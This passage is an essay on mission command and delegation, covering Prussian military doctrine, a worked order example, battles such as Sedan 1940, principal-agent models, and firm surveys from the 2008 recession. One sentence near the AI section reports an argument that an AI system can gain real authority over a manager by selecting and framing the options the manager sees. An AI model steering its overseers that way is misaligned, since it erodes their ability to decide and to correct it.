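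Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, put the idea into instructions for senior commanders in 1869. *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes his advice to order no more than is absolutely necessary and plan no further than one can foresee. The higher the commander, the shorter and more general his orders should be, and each level below adds the detail it needs. The German name, *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", came into use later.

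The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) presents mission command as a fairly steady development from the battle of Jena, which it misdates to 1809, to the German drill regulations of 1888. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, uses research by Stephan Leistenschneider and Marco Sigg to show that the development was much less orderly. Scharnhorst's reforms only prepared for the change in command, which began in December 1858, when Prussia's Prince Regent told his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors. In the wars that followed, some commanders urged their subordinates to act independently and others stopped them from doing so.

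Officers known as "normal-tacticians" then argued that a modern infantry attack was too complicated to leave to individual judgment. They wanted the whole army to practice the same formations and fire control in peacetime. The army rejected this view in its 1888 regulations, but the dispute continued until it confirmed its position in new regulations in 1906. Between the world wars, officers reopened the question by asking whether radio had removed much of the need for independence.

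Practice also varied. Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, because radio and the habit of leading from the front let commanders direct their subordinates closely. A training document from 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 percent. These divisions were mostly on the defensive, so they may have had less use for initiative than others. Sigg also found generals who exceeded or contradicted their orders out of ambition and rivalry.

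Vandergriff, a retired American officer who wants the U.S. Army to adopt the German approach more fully, describes a culture of initiative that reached down to the individual soldier. Sigg's evidence does not fit that description well. Armies that copy "the German system" are copying ideals that the Germans argued over for decades and applied unevenly.

### One order written two ways

Suppose a brigade is going to attack the town of Weston at 9:00 in the morning. Enemy reserves to the north could reach the town by a road on the far side of a river, and the brigade commander wants one of her battalions, several hundred soldiers, to stop them. She could write a detailed order:

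> Second Battalion will leave camp at 05:00, take the mill road, cross the river by the stone bridge at 06:30 and occupy Hill 40 by 08:00. It will place its antitank missiles on the eastern slope and report when they are ready.

Or she could write a mission order:

> The brigade will take Weston this morning, starting at 09:00. Second Battalion will keep enemy reserves from reaching Weston by the north road until noon. Stay north of the railway, because our artillery will fire south of it from 08:30. Report your position once you can cover the road.

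At 06:15 the battalion's scouts reach the stone bridge and find it destroyed.

Under the detailed order, the battalion commander knows that he should be on Hill 40 but not why. He radios headquarters, where a staff officer looks for another crossing, checks that no other unit needs the roads leading to it, and sends a new order at 07:15. The nearest safe ford is two hours' march to the north, and the hill is another hour beyond it, so the battalion arrives at 10:15, after the enemy reserves drove past at 09:30.

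If the radio had failed, he would have had to wait or guess. He might well have tried a ford five miles to the south and been crossing it when his own side's artillery opened fire, since nobody had told him about the railway.

Under the mission order, he knows that his objective is the road rather than the hill. Half a mile north of the bridge, the road runs along the far bank within range of his missiles, so he stays on the near bank. He has the missiles in place by 07:15 and reports his position.

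Much of the difference comes from telling the subordinate the purpose. If the brigade commander had added a sentence to the detailed order saying what the hill was for, his subordinate could have suggested the near bank as soon as he called. But if the subordinate's radio had been dead, he would have known what to do without knowing whether he was allowed to do it. The mission order tells him the purpose and also gives him permission to act on it.

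The battalion commander still doesn't know everything that headquarters knows. The brigade's fuel trucks may need that bridge at noon, so he has to report that it is down even though he no longer needs it himself. Otherwise nobody will send engineers to replace it. If there had been no good position on the near bank, he might have led his battalion to a ford that another battalion was already using.

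### Intent, limits and the explanation back

The purpose in the mission order is part of what armies call the commander's intent, a short statement of why the operation is happening and what the situation should be when it ends. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. Subordinates should also understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. For example, if the division needs the north road for its advance the next day, the battalion commander shouldn't blow it up.

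A subordinate is supposed to follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation. He then considers whether a change would serve the commander's intent, and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units. If there is time, he contacts his commander first. If he can't get through, or would lose the opportunity by waiting, he has to act and report afterward. American doctrine makes this a duty, so an officer who just waits at the broken bridge has failed, even though he disobeyed no order.

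German doctrine justifies departing from an order when the situation has fundamentally changed, which leaves room for argument about what counts as fundamental. Sonnenberger observes that historical examples suggest people can judge such a departure only afterward, by whether it succeeded, which is little help to an officer who has to decide beforehand.

Commanders can catch some misunderstandings before anyone sets out. In Marine Corps University's *Confirmation Brief*, a subordinate explains to the commander how he understands the intent and how he plans to accomplish the mission. The commander can then find gaps in the plan and conflicts with other units' plans. In the example, she might learn that he was relying on the same ford as another battalion.

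Similarly, in April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources. Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it as early as possible. Sherman sent it six days later and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant, which showed that he understood how his campaign fitted into the larger one.

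### What an army needs first

The battalion commander had under an hour to judge the ground, the range of his weapons and the enemy's likely route. Mission command is expensive by Babbage's reasoning, because the army must pay for planning skill at every level. Vandergriff attributes German success to the strict selection and long education of officers, who had to be knowledgeable, independent and glad to take responsibility.

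Officers also need enough shared training to predict what the others will do. General J. Lawton Collins commanded an American corps in Europe from June 1944, and his staff stayed with him almost continuously. He visited his main subordinates to discuss decisions in person, and his corps issued only 20 field orders during the campaign, about two a month. A new headquarters would probably need more.

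Subordinates will not use their freedom if they expect punishment for an honest mistake. The U.S. Army tells commanders to accept such mistakes, especially in training, where they do the least harm, but not mistakes that an officer keeps repeating or makes by acting outside the commander's intent. The German army considered indecision worse than a wrong decision. That attitude, along with the habit of leading from the front, exposed officers to great danger. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, according to Stahel, one panzer division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers.

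Peacetime armies find these conditions hard to maintain, and an army can evidently teach mission command for years without practicing it much. In a 2019 article cited by War Room, a journal of the U.S. Army War College, three American officers complained that the bureaucracy of life on base often conflicted with mission command. *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (Lythgoe, 2020) cites personality research in which officers selected for the War College scored below the general population on openness to experience, and those selected to command brigades scored lower still. Lythgoe thinks American commanders control too much because they distrust their subordinates and dislike risk.

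### The evidence from battle

*Command in War* (1985), by the historian Martin van Creveld, is the best-known comparison of command systems and covers antiquity to the Vietnam War. Van Creveld argued that an army without enough information for its task can either try to collect and process more or organize itself so that each part needs less, and that the second approach had generally worked better. On the Somme in 1916, for example, British commanders tied their infantry to detailed timetables, whereas in the German offensives of 1918 the assault troops had more freedom to exploit weak points.

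Van Creveld's cases show clearly how a command system can fail, but he chose the campaigns, and each succeeded or failed for many reasons. And the German offensives of 1918 ended in defeat.

Admirers of mission command often cite the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Heinz Guderian's three panzer divisions reached the river on May 12. Lythgoe points out that they had rehearsed the crossing before the campaign, and that Guderian's staff issued a detailed order for it. One division's order included a matrix for coordinating artillery and other fire. On May 13 the division in the center broke through, while the French held up the other two.

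That night the center division's commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pushed on without orders, knowing that Guderian wanted armored units to keep going after a breakthrough. By morning he held a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. When scouts reported that French tanks were gathering, Guderian, who was forward with Kirchner, raced back to the river and had a tank regiment sent across. The German tanks narrowly beat the French to a ridge near the village of Bulson and drove off the counterattack. Kirchner's initiative won the ground, but he might have lost his division if his superior had not coordinated its rescue.

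The French army had trained for what it called methodical battle, in which senior commanders controlled carefully planned attacks. This required good communications and an enemy who moved at a similar pace, and the French had neither at Sedan. Germany had few advantages in overall numbers, as Vandergriff notes, so numbers are a poor explanation for its victory. But the French division at Sedan consisted largely of reservists, German aircraft had bombed it for hours, and France had sent many of its best mobile troops into Belgium. Because of these other differences, Sedan can't show how much fast decisions near the front contributed, though it is reasonable evidence that they helped.

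### The case against extreme decentralization

Some American officers define mission command as pushing decisions down to the lowest possible level. Lythgoe considers this dangerous, mainly because units have to support one another. Gunners, for example, need to know where their own infantry will be, and a battalion that changes its route without telling them may walk into their fire. The U.S. Army therefore advises tighter control when many units must act together in a short time, as in crossing a defended river or breaching a minefield, and looser control in a pursuit.

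The German army learned something similar on the way to Sedan, when its columns had to pass through the Ardennes forest on a few narrow roads. Any unit that left its place in the schedule delayed everyone behind it. On the second day Ewald von Kleist, Guderian's superior, blamed the resulting trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with death.

Israel's 1956 and 1967 wars with Egypt allow a rough comparison of looser and tighter control within one army. In 1956 Israeli brigades fought almost independently with little more than a statement of intent. Some did well, but they failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The army then gave higher commanders more control, and in 1967 it won far more decisively. One division improvised its way along the Sinai coast while another carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position.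 Lythgoe, who relies partly on van Creveld here, concludes that commanders should adjust control to the situation. The comparison is suggestive, but in 1967 Israel also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning, which made the ground fighting easier.

Lythgoe also argues that a shared understanding of the commander's intent goes out of date, just as a detailed plan does. Officers who agreed at dawn about what was happening may understand it quite differently by evening. He wants commanders to coordinate their units, let them use their initiative, collect reports and then coordinate again. On this view, asking a subordinate for a report doesn't intrude on his freedom, because without it nobody can send him tanks when he gets into trouble.

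Initiative can do more damage at higher levels. In September 1914 Alexander von Kluck, who commanded the German army nearest Paris, had orders to follow behind the neighboring army and guard its flank. His army was already ahead of its neighbor, and he kept advancing. When the French attacked his flank, he turned to face them and opened a gap between the two German armies. British and French troops advanced into it, and the Germans retreated from the Marne. Kluck had some justification, since obeying would have meant halting while the enemy got away, but he could not see the whole front.

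Germany lost both world wars, and no way of writing orders could have made up for fighting several stronger powers at once. Lythgoe adds that at Kursk in 1943 German initiative counted for little against a Soviet defense that was ready for the attack. These defeats show that an army can be very good at winning engagements and still lose because its leaders chose the wrong war or the wrong place to attack. They don't show that mission command was a mistake, and Hitler's interference in tactical decisions makes it even harder to judge.

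### Doctrine in 2025 and 2026

The U.S. Army's 2019 manual remains its basic statement of mission command. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) still treated it as current in October 2026. Recent changes concern the conditions in which commanders will apply it. In March 2025 the Army revised its main operations manual for a battlefield under constant drone surveillance, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority*. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October, calls for faster decisions because constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time to make them.

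Less time is a reason to let the person on the spot decide. But the Army is also introducing Next Generation Command and Control, a system that *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) describes as part of a revolution in how the Army makes decisions and communicates orders. Better information can support local or central decisions. The battalion commander could use it to find another crossing, or the brigade commander could use it to choose one for him.

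Berntsen and colleagues found both effects in American operations between 1989 and 1993. Equipment for small units, such as satellite navigation and night-vision sights, mostly helped junior leaders act on their own. Networks that gave headquarters a nearly live picture of the battlefield tended to reduce trust between levels of command. They scored selected events as helping or hindering mission command, so the result depends on which events they chose and how they judged them, but it is consistent with Sigg's findings on radio in the German army.

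## When a planner should delegate to someone who knows more

The battalion commander knows more about the river, and the brigade commander knows more about the rest of the battle. Economists use mathematical models to study who should decide in such cases. The models have a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it. If both wanted exactly the same thing and one of them already had the information, Hayek's argument would settle the matter, and the decision should go to whoever had the information, as Dessein and Holden (2017) note in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*. The models deal with harder cases, in which the agent has aims of his own or won't gather information unless he expects to use it.

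### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but they usually know too little to overrule it.

Suppose a plant manager (the principal) has to buy a machine, and one of her engineers (the agent) will install it. Some of the many machines in the catalog would be expensive mistakes, and at first neither of them can tell which. Each can study the catalog and learn either everything about the machines or nothing. The manager learns everything with probability E, and the engineer with probability e. A higher probability takes more effort, given by C(E) for the manager and c(e) for the engineer.

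The manager would gain B from her favorite machine, and the engineer would gain b from his, perhaps because it would teach him a skill he could take to another job. His favorite is worth αB to her on average, and hers is worth βb to him. α and β measure congruence, which is how closely their interests agree. If α is 0.6, his favorite gives her an average of 60 percent of what her own would.

If the manager keeps formal authority and has learned about the machines, she buys her favorite. If only the engineer has learned about them, he recommends his favorite and she approves it, so he has real authority without formal authority. She does best to approve his proposal because it gives her αB on average, while buying nothing would gain her nothing and picking a machine at random would probably lose money.

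This assumes that the engineer's favorite machine is never bad for her. Aghion and Tirole point out that if he might favor a machine that would lose her money, she can refuse to approve any machine until he gives her evidence that it won't. This works only if she can check the evidence.

When the manager keeps authority, the expected payoffs are:

- Manager: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)
- Engineer: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

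When she delegates, the engineer buys his favorite if he knows which it is, and otherwise takes her suggestion if she has one:

- Manager: eαB + (1 − e)EB − C(E)
- Engineer: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − c(e)

Each of them works until a little more effort would cost as much as it would bring in. Writing C′ and c′ for the cost of that last bit of effort, the conditions are:

| | Manager's effort | Engineer's effort |
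|---|---|---|
| Manager keeps authority | (1 − αe)B = C′(E) | (1 − E)b = c′(e) |
| Manager delegates | (1 − e)B = C′(E) | (1 − βE)b = c′(e) |

While the manager has authority, the engineer's study is useful to him only if the manager has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. Once the engineer has authority, nobody can overrule him, so he has more reason to study. The manager has less reason to study, because she can use what she learns only if the engineer has learned nothing.

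### The example in numbers

Let B and b both equal 1, let the manager's cost be E² and the engineer's 0.625e², and let α and β both be 0.6. If the manager keeps authority, the conditions become 1 − 0.6e = 2E and 1 − E = 1.25e. Solving them gives E = 0.342 and e = 0.526, so her payoff is

0.342 + 0.658 × 0.526 × 0.6 − 0.342² = 0.433.

If she delegates, the conditions are 1 − e = 2E and 1 − 0.6E = 1.25e. The engineer's probability of learning about the machines rises to 0.737, hers falls to 0.132, and her payoff is 0.459. She loses some control over the choice, but she puts in less effort and is more likely to get a decent machine.

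With α and β at 0.3, the answer reverses:

| Congruence (α and β) | Who has authority | E | e | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Manager | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.433 |
| 0.6 | Engineer | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.459 |
| 0.3 | Manager | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.323 |
| 0.3 | Engineer | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.245 |

The engineer still works much harder when he has authority, but now he uses what he learns to buy a machine worth little to her. With these costs, the two arrangements are equally good for her when congruence is 0.5.

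Now suppose the engineer's effort doesn't depend on who decides, with e fixed at 0.7 and α back at 0.6. If the manager keeps authority, she chooses E = 0.29 and gets 0.504. If she delegates, she chooses E = 0.15 and gets 0.443, so she no longer gains by delegating.

This holds for any fixed E and e. The two arrangements lead to different purchases only when both people know about the machines, which happens with probability eE. In that case she gets B if she has authority and αB if he does, so keeping authority raises her expected payoff by eE(1 − α)B, or eE(1 − α) when B is 1. She can do better still by adjusting her own effort. The initiative argument therefore gives her a reason to delegate to a person or machine only if that person or machine works harder when given authority.

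Aghion and Tirole give a second reason to delegate, which doesn't depend on effort. Some decisions, such as how the agent dresses, matter much more to the agent than to the principal. If the principal leaves those decisions to him, the agent will accept a lower wage or give up some other decision. By the same logic, part of the higher pay in Taylor's shops may have compensated machinists for losing decisions they had valued making.

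### Managers who are too busy to interfere

A principal who has little time to investigate can also encourage initiative without giving up formal authority. Suppose the plant manager keeps authority in the example with congruence of 0.6, but other duties double her cost of effort to 2E². She studies the catalog less, the engineer studies it more, and her payoff rises from 0.433 to 0.453. If she could not study it at all, she would get 0.48, which is more than she would get by delegating. With congruence of 0.3, however, doubling her cost of effort lowers her payoff from 0.323 to 0.273.

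The busy manager benefits because the engineer can predict that she won't interfere. A manager with spare time might promise not to interfere, but once the engineer has done the work, she would be tempted to look into the machines herself and overrule him. Formal delegation removes that temptation, at least if she can't take the decision back.

Some organizations let an agent act without approval but allow the principal to stop him later at a cost. If canceling the engineer's order means paying a large fee, the manager will cancel only when the order is much worse for her than the alternative. Aghion and Tirole found that this kind of delegation falls between the other two in how much initiative it encourages and how much control the principal gives up.

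Intervention can also motivate people. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) gives the example of Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Designers often described his involvement as motivating.

In their model, the agent looks for an idea and the principal then investigates what it would be worth to each of them. The principal has more reason to investigate if she has authority. She may reject an idea that the agent likes, but she may also save both of them from a bad one. When their interests are close enough and her information is valuable enough, her involvement makes his search more worthwhile, so he would work less if she delegated.

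The disagreement with Aghion and Tirole is about whether the principal's work replaces the agent's or adds to it. A manager who studies the same catalog as her engineer may make his work useless, but if she tests the machine he proposes, she may make his work more valuable. Apple is an example of the second possibility but not a test of it, since people who enjoyed having their work tested this way were presumably more likely to stay.

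### Advice from someone who wants more

Wouter Dessein found a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on effort. In his model, the agent already has the information but won't report it accurately if the principal will use it to make a decision the agent dislikes.

Suppose a division needs a new building, and the right budget is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $1 million. Only the division manager knows the right amount. Headquarters wants to spend exactly that, but the manager always wants $100,000 more. With budgets measured in millions of dollars, his bias is 0.1, and the loss to headquarters is the square of the gap between what it spends and the right amount.

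Headquarters might ask him for the figure and subtract $100,000, but he would expect that and add $200,000, so no exact report is credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such an adviser can reveal only which of several ranges the true figure falls in.

Here he can credibly report only whether the right figure is below or above $300,000. Headquarters then sets the budget at the middle of the reported range, $150,000 or $650,000. If the right figure is exactly $300,000, he wants $400,000, halfway between those two budgets, so he doesn't care which one he gets. With a smaller figure he prefers to say "low," and with a larger one, "high." Headquarters loses 0.031 on average because it learns so little. If it lets him set the budget, he overspends by $100,000 every time, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010.

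If he wants an extra $300,000, he will ask for the larger budget whatever the truth is, so headquarters learns nothing. It spends $500,000 and loses 0.083 on average. The loss from delegating would be 0.3², or 0.090, so headquarters should now decide for itself, even though it is only guessing.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. In the budget example, delegating is better up to a bias of about 0.29, and advice becomes worthless at 0.25, so headquarters should delegate whenever the advice would have been worth anything.

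Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A manager who fears a veto has reason to propose whatever the principal will accept, so his proposal reveals less about what the division needs.

But a principal can do better than either extreme by limiting what the agent may choose. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) describes this as the central subject of delegation theory, in which the principal commits to a set of permitted actions and the agent chooses from them once he has the information.

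In the budget example, the best limit is a simple cap. With a bias of 0.1, headquarters should let the division manager spend anything up to $900,000, and with a bias of 0.3, anything up to $700,000:

| Bias | Headquarters decides on his advice | He decides freely | He decides under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

The cap matters most when the bias is large. It resembles the limits in a mission order.

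All this assumes that headquarters lets the manager's decision stand. If he budgets $600,000, headquarters can work out that he needed $500,000 and will want to take back the difference. Once he expects that, his choice becomes only biased advice. Headquarters might instead restrict its own choices. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a principal who still decides but commits to only a few possible decisions, each tilted toward what the agent wants. The agent then has less reason to mislead the principal, who can end up better off than if she had delegated.

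### When decisions have to fit together

In the budget example, one division's decision doesn't affect another's. Suppose instead that a company sells a product in two countries. Each country's manager knows what local customers want, but the company saves money if the two versions share parts. It might seem that headquarters should make the decisions if sharing parts saves enough money.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) showed that this reasoning can fail. Each manager cares more about his own division's profit than the other division's. If headquarters decides, he expects a compromise, so he exaggerates how unusual his customers are. When sharing parts matters more, headquarters gives less weight to local tastes, so he exaggerates more.

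If the managers decide for themselves, each has to predict the other's design. A mismatch hurts both, so they listen to each other more carefully as sharing parts becomes more important. They still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks and eventually disappears. With two similar divisions, decentralization is better if the managers' interests are close enough, even when coordination is extremely important. Centralization is better when the managers strongly favor their own divisions and coordination is important enough, as Alonso and colleagues also found.

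Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, tried something like the decentralized arrangement. In 1923 he set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas. It had no power over the divisions and usually just passed information between them.

Given the model, Lythgoe's case for tight control over units that must act together seems less general. But the model's managers can talk to each other before they decide. Two battalions heading for the same ford may have no working radio, even though they have good reason to talk.

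### Paying to stay in charge

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a laboratory game, played mostly by students in Zurich. In each round, a principal and an agent faced 36 cards. One card paid the principal 40 points, and another paid the agent 40. A third, lying face up, paid each of them 10, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the agent. Both players could then buy a chance of seeing what all the cards were worth.

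In two versions of the game, the agent's favorite card also paid the principal 35 points. She would lose little by letting him choose, and a principal who cared only about money should always have delegated. But principals delegated only 35.5 percent of the time in the first version and 42.7 percent in the second. Those who delegated earned 30 percent more than those who kept control in the first version, and 45 percent more in the second.

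The people who delegated may have been better players, so the difference in earnings could overstate how much the others lost by keeping control. But the researchers also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work under each arrangement. By the principals' own estimates, 68 percent of the decisions to keep control in the first version, and 92 percent in the second, lowered their expected earnings.

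Inexperience explains only part of this. In another version, with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the second half. A dislike of being overruled seems to explain more. Sometimes a principal who had delegated found her best card, but the agent chose his own. She was less likely to delegate in the next round than a principal who had found nothing, although both principals earned the same from the agent's card. Regret might produce the same pattern, since the first principal knew what she would have earned by keeping control.

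The experiment also supports the initiative argument. Players with authority made more effort than the model predicted, and those without it made less. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players without authority made no effort, even though a little effort was almost always worth its small cost.

Dessein and Holden cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, people valued the right to decide at an average of 17 percent of the money at stake. In the other, the average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to control the outcome. These results are better evidence that people want control for its own sake than anything Noble could get from company records, because the participants clearly gave up money for it. But the sums were small, and the principals were not managers with careers to protect.

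Dessein and Holden also modeled companies whose managers enjoy making decisions, and found that the problem tends to be worst at the top. A middle manager who doesn't know what to do can hand the decision to a worker who does. A chief executive in the same position can hand it to a middle manager, who may not know either, or straight to the worker, whose aims are further from her own. Either way, she gains less from delegating than the middle manager does. She can then make the company worse off even if she is a better judge than anyone below her.

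### Dividing authority between a person and an AI system

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a principal who has a human agent and an AI system. The AI system needs no effort and finds the principal's favorite project with probability E. The human has to work to learn anything and prefers a different project. The principal gives one of them the final decision.

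If the AI system has authority, the human's work matters only when the AI system finds nothing. The human therefore works less, and even less as the AI system improves. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel."

With one of the cost functions they use, e²/2, the effect is large. Let B and b equal 1, and let the human's favorite project be worth 0.9 to the principal. Without an AI system, he works until he is certain to find it, and she gets 0.9. Now she adds an AI system that succeeds half the time and gives it the final decision. The human's chance of finding his project falls to 0.5, and her payoff is

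0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725.

She would have been better off without the AI system, which would have to succeed about 89 percent of the time before she gained from it. If the human kept the final decision, the threshold would be above 90 percent, because he would still count on the system as a backup.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a less reliable AI system to a more reliable one. She may even prefer one that makes choices the human agent dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. If the AI system has little effect on his effort, or if his interests are far from hers, a better system always helps. The model leaves out that he might quit, which seems a likely response to an AI system deliberately set against him.

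The subordinate in this model is human. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system can also gain real authority over a manager if it selects the options the manager sees and frames the trade-offs between them.

### Waiting, reading and explaining

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can check hard evidence instantly and without effort. Urgency matters only because it leaves her less time to investigate, which gives the agent more real authority. The model leaves out delays like the one at the broken bridge, where the battalion lost an hour waiting for a new order and the enemy got through.

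Delay can make delegation the better choice even when the agent's effort is fixed. In the example with e at 0.7, the plant manager gained about 0.062 by keeping authority, or about 6 percent of what her favorite machine is worth. If the average loss from waiting for her decision is larger than that, she should delegate.

Reading proposals also takes time. At ten minutes each, forty proposals a day would take her six hours and forty minutes, even if she approved every one. Garicano's model accounts for a specialist's time but assumes that everyone wants the same thing. Team theory, an older body of work on organizations where communication takes time or other resources, makes the same assumption, and Alonso and colleagues contrast their own approach with it. Few models include both these demands of communication and conflicting interests, so a manager who faces both has little guidance.

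The models of advice also assume that the agent could report what he knows if he wanted to, but Polanyi argued that people often can't. Suppose the division manager wants what headquarters wants but can describe the building he needs only as "small" or "large." Headquarters would then spend $250,000 or $750,000 and lose 0.021 on average, about twice what it loses by delegating to a manager who knows the exact figure but always overspends by $100,000.

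## Whether decentralized firms perform better

In the models, some principals make money by delegating and others lose it, so theory alone can't tell us whether firms in general would gain by delegating more. To find out, economists have surveyed thousands of firms about who makes which decisions and compared how the firms perform. They have also run experiments that give randomly chosen people extra authority. In this research, decentralization means moving the right to decide from headquarters or managers to people nearer the work.

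### What the surveys ask

Researchers usually measure decentralization by asking plant managers what they may do without permission. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) relied partly on the World Management Survey, whose interviewers telephoned plant managers in 2006. The interviewers asked managers how much they could invest without headquarters' approval. They also asked who decided on new products, sales and marketing, and hiring a permanent shop-floor worker, and scored each of these three answers from 1 (headquarters decides everything) to 5 (the plant manager does).

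The interviewers did not tell managers they were being scored, because a manager who knew might exaggerate his independence. They asked open questions, such as what agreement the plant would need from headquarters to introduce a new product. They also knew nothing about the firm's finances, since that knowledge might have led them to give successful firms higher scores. The researchers then put the four answers on a common scale and averaged them.

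This scale measures only how much authority headquarters gives the plant manager, who may pass none of it on to the workers. A plant can therefore score high while its workers follow instruction cards as strict as Taylor's.

Even with a good measure of performance, comparing decentralized firms with centralized ones can mislead a researcher. Suppose clothing makers earn a profit margin of 10 percent if they let plant managers decide and 8 percent if they don't, because fashions change quickly. Cement makers face steadier demand and earn 12 percent with delegation and 14 percent without it. If every firm chooses the more profitable arrangement, all the clothing makers decentralize and all the cement makers centralize. The researcher sees margins of 10 percent in decentralized firms and 14 percent in centralized ones, and concludes that decentralization lowers margins by four points, when it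 actually raises them by two points in every firm that uses it.

The comparison can also overstate the benefit of decentralization. Owners may relax control when business is good, in which case success causes decentralization. Decentralized firms tend to have better-educated workers and more computers, either of which might explain higher output.

### Firms in the Great Recession

To get around this problem, Aghion and colleagues used the 2008 financial crisis, when many firms were suddenly organized for the wrong conditions. Few firms had expected the crisis, and firms change their organization slowly, so most entered the recession with whatever arrangement had suited them before.

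The researchers used World Management Survey data on 1,330 manufacturing firms in ten countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and answers to a Census Bureau questionnaire from 8,800 American plants. The Bureau sent out the questionnaire in 2010 and asked managers to recall who had made the decisions in 2005, so only the international scores date from before the crisis. Later events may have influenced what the American managers remembered about 2005.

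To measure how hard the crisis hit each firm, they compared exports from its industry and country in 2008 and 2009 with exports in the two years before. For the American plants, they used exports of the particular products each plant made. They then divided firms by whether these exports had fallen and by whether the firm's decentralization score was above average:

| Average change in sales per year | International firms | American plants |
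|---|---|---|
| Exports held up, centralized | −2.8% | −5.8% |
| Exports held up, decentralized | −3.5% | −6.3% |
| Exports fell, centralized | −11.0% | −11.1% |
| Exports fell, decentralized | −8.2% | −8.0% |

Where exports fell, decentralized firms lost about three percentage points less of their sales each year than centralized firms. They did slightly worse where exports held up, but the difference was so small that it could easily be chance. The median firm in the international survey had sales of $67 million. In a market where exports fell, three years at these rates would leave a decentralized firm of that size with about $4.5 million more in annual sales than a centralized one.

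The researchers also estimated how the advantage grew with the size of the shock, after allowing for differences between industries, countries and years. Each 1 percent fall in exports reduced annual sales growth by 0.062 percentage points at a firm with an average decentralization score, but by only 0.020 points at a firm one standard deviation more decentralized. Roughly one firm in six would be more decentralized than that. A 20 percent fall in exports would therefore reduce annual growth by 1.2 points at the average firm and 0.4 points at the more decentralized one.

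By the same estimates, decentralization was associated with faster growth only where exports were growing by less than about 8 percent a year. Two-thirds of the international firms were in such markets during the recession, but only 12 percent had been before it. The threshold is imprecise, but it is consistent with the view of Aghion and colleagues that decentralization is the wrong choice in many environments. They claim only that it helped the average firm in bad times.

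Several checks make the result more convincing. Before the crisis, decentralized firms had no advantage in the industries it later hit hardest. The result also remained after the researchers controlled for management quality, firm size and workers' education. And among plants owned by the same American company, the more independent ones held up better in the hard-hit markets. Those plants shared a chief executive, so a better chief executive can't explain the difference.

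But headquarters may give the most freedom to its ablest plant managers, who would cope better with a slump anyway. The researchers could control for a manager's age and the plant's management practices, but hardly for good judgment. The decentralized plants' advantage also disappeared after about five years, and by 2012 the centralized American plants in the worst-hit industries were recovering faster.

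### Localists and centralists

Managers have long disagreed about who should decide in a crisis. During the slump of 1920 and 1921, the chemical company DuPont was losing money on everything except explosives. Frederik Pickard, one of its senior managers, wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority. His colleague H. Fletcher Brown wanted each line of business to adjust on its own. Brown won, and in September 1921 DuPont gave the head of each industrial department full responsibility for that department, subject only to the executive committee. General Motors reorganized during the same slump with nearly the opposite aim, because it wanted to coordinate divisions that had been running themselves.

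Advice on centralization was still inconsistent in 2009. That June, the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research firm, told companies that success in the recession did not come from centralization, but in December it told them to centralize.

Aghion and colleagues call these the "localist" and "centralist" views. Localists expect conditions in a crisis to change too fast for headquarters to keep up, while centralists expect the crisis to require closures and layoffs that a plant manager will resist. Both can happen in the same recession, so the sales figures show only that the localist effect was larger on average.

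If the localists are right about the reason, decentralization should have helped most where conditions became most unsettled. The researchers measured this by product churn, the number of products a plant adds or drops over five years divided by the average number it makes. A plant that makes ten products, drops three and adds three has a churn of 0.6. Decentralized plants did better in industries where churn had risen more. But when the researchers included churn in their estimates, the advantage linked to falling exports shrank by only about a quarter. When they used the volatility of share prices instead, it shrank by a third in the international data. These results give the localists some support, but they leave most of the advantage unexplained, and the shrinkage is small compared with the margin of error.

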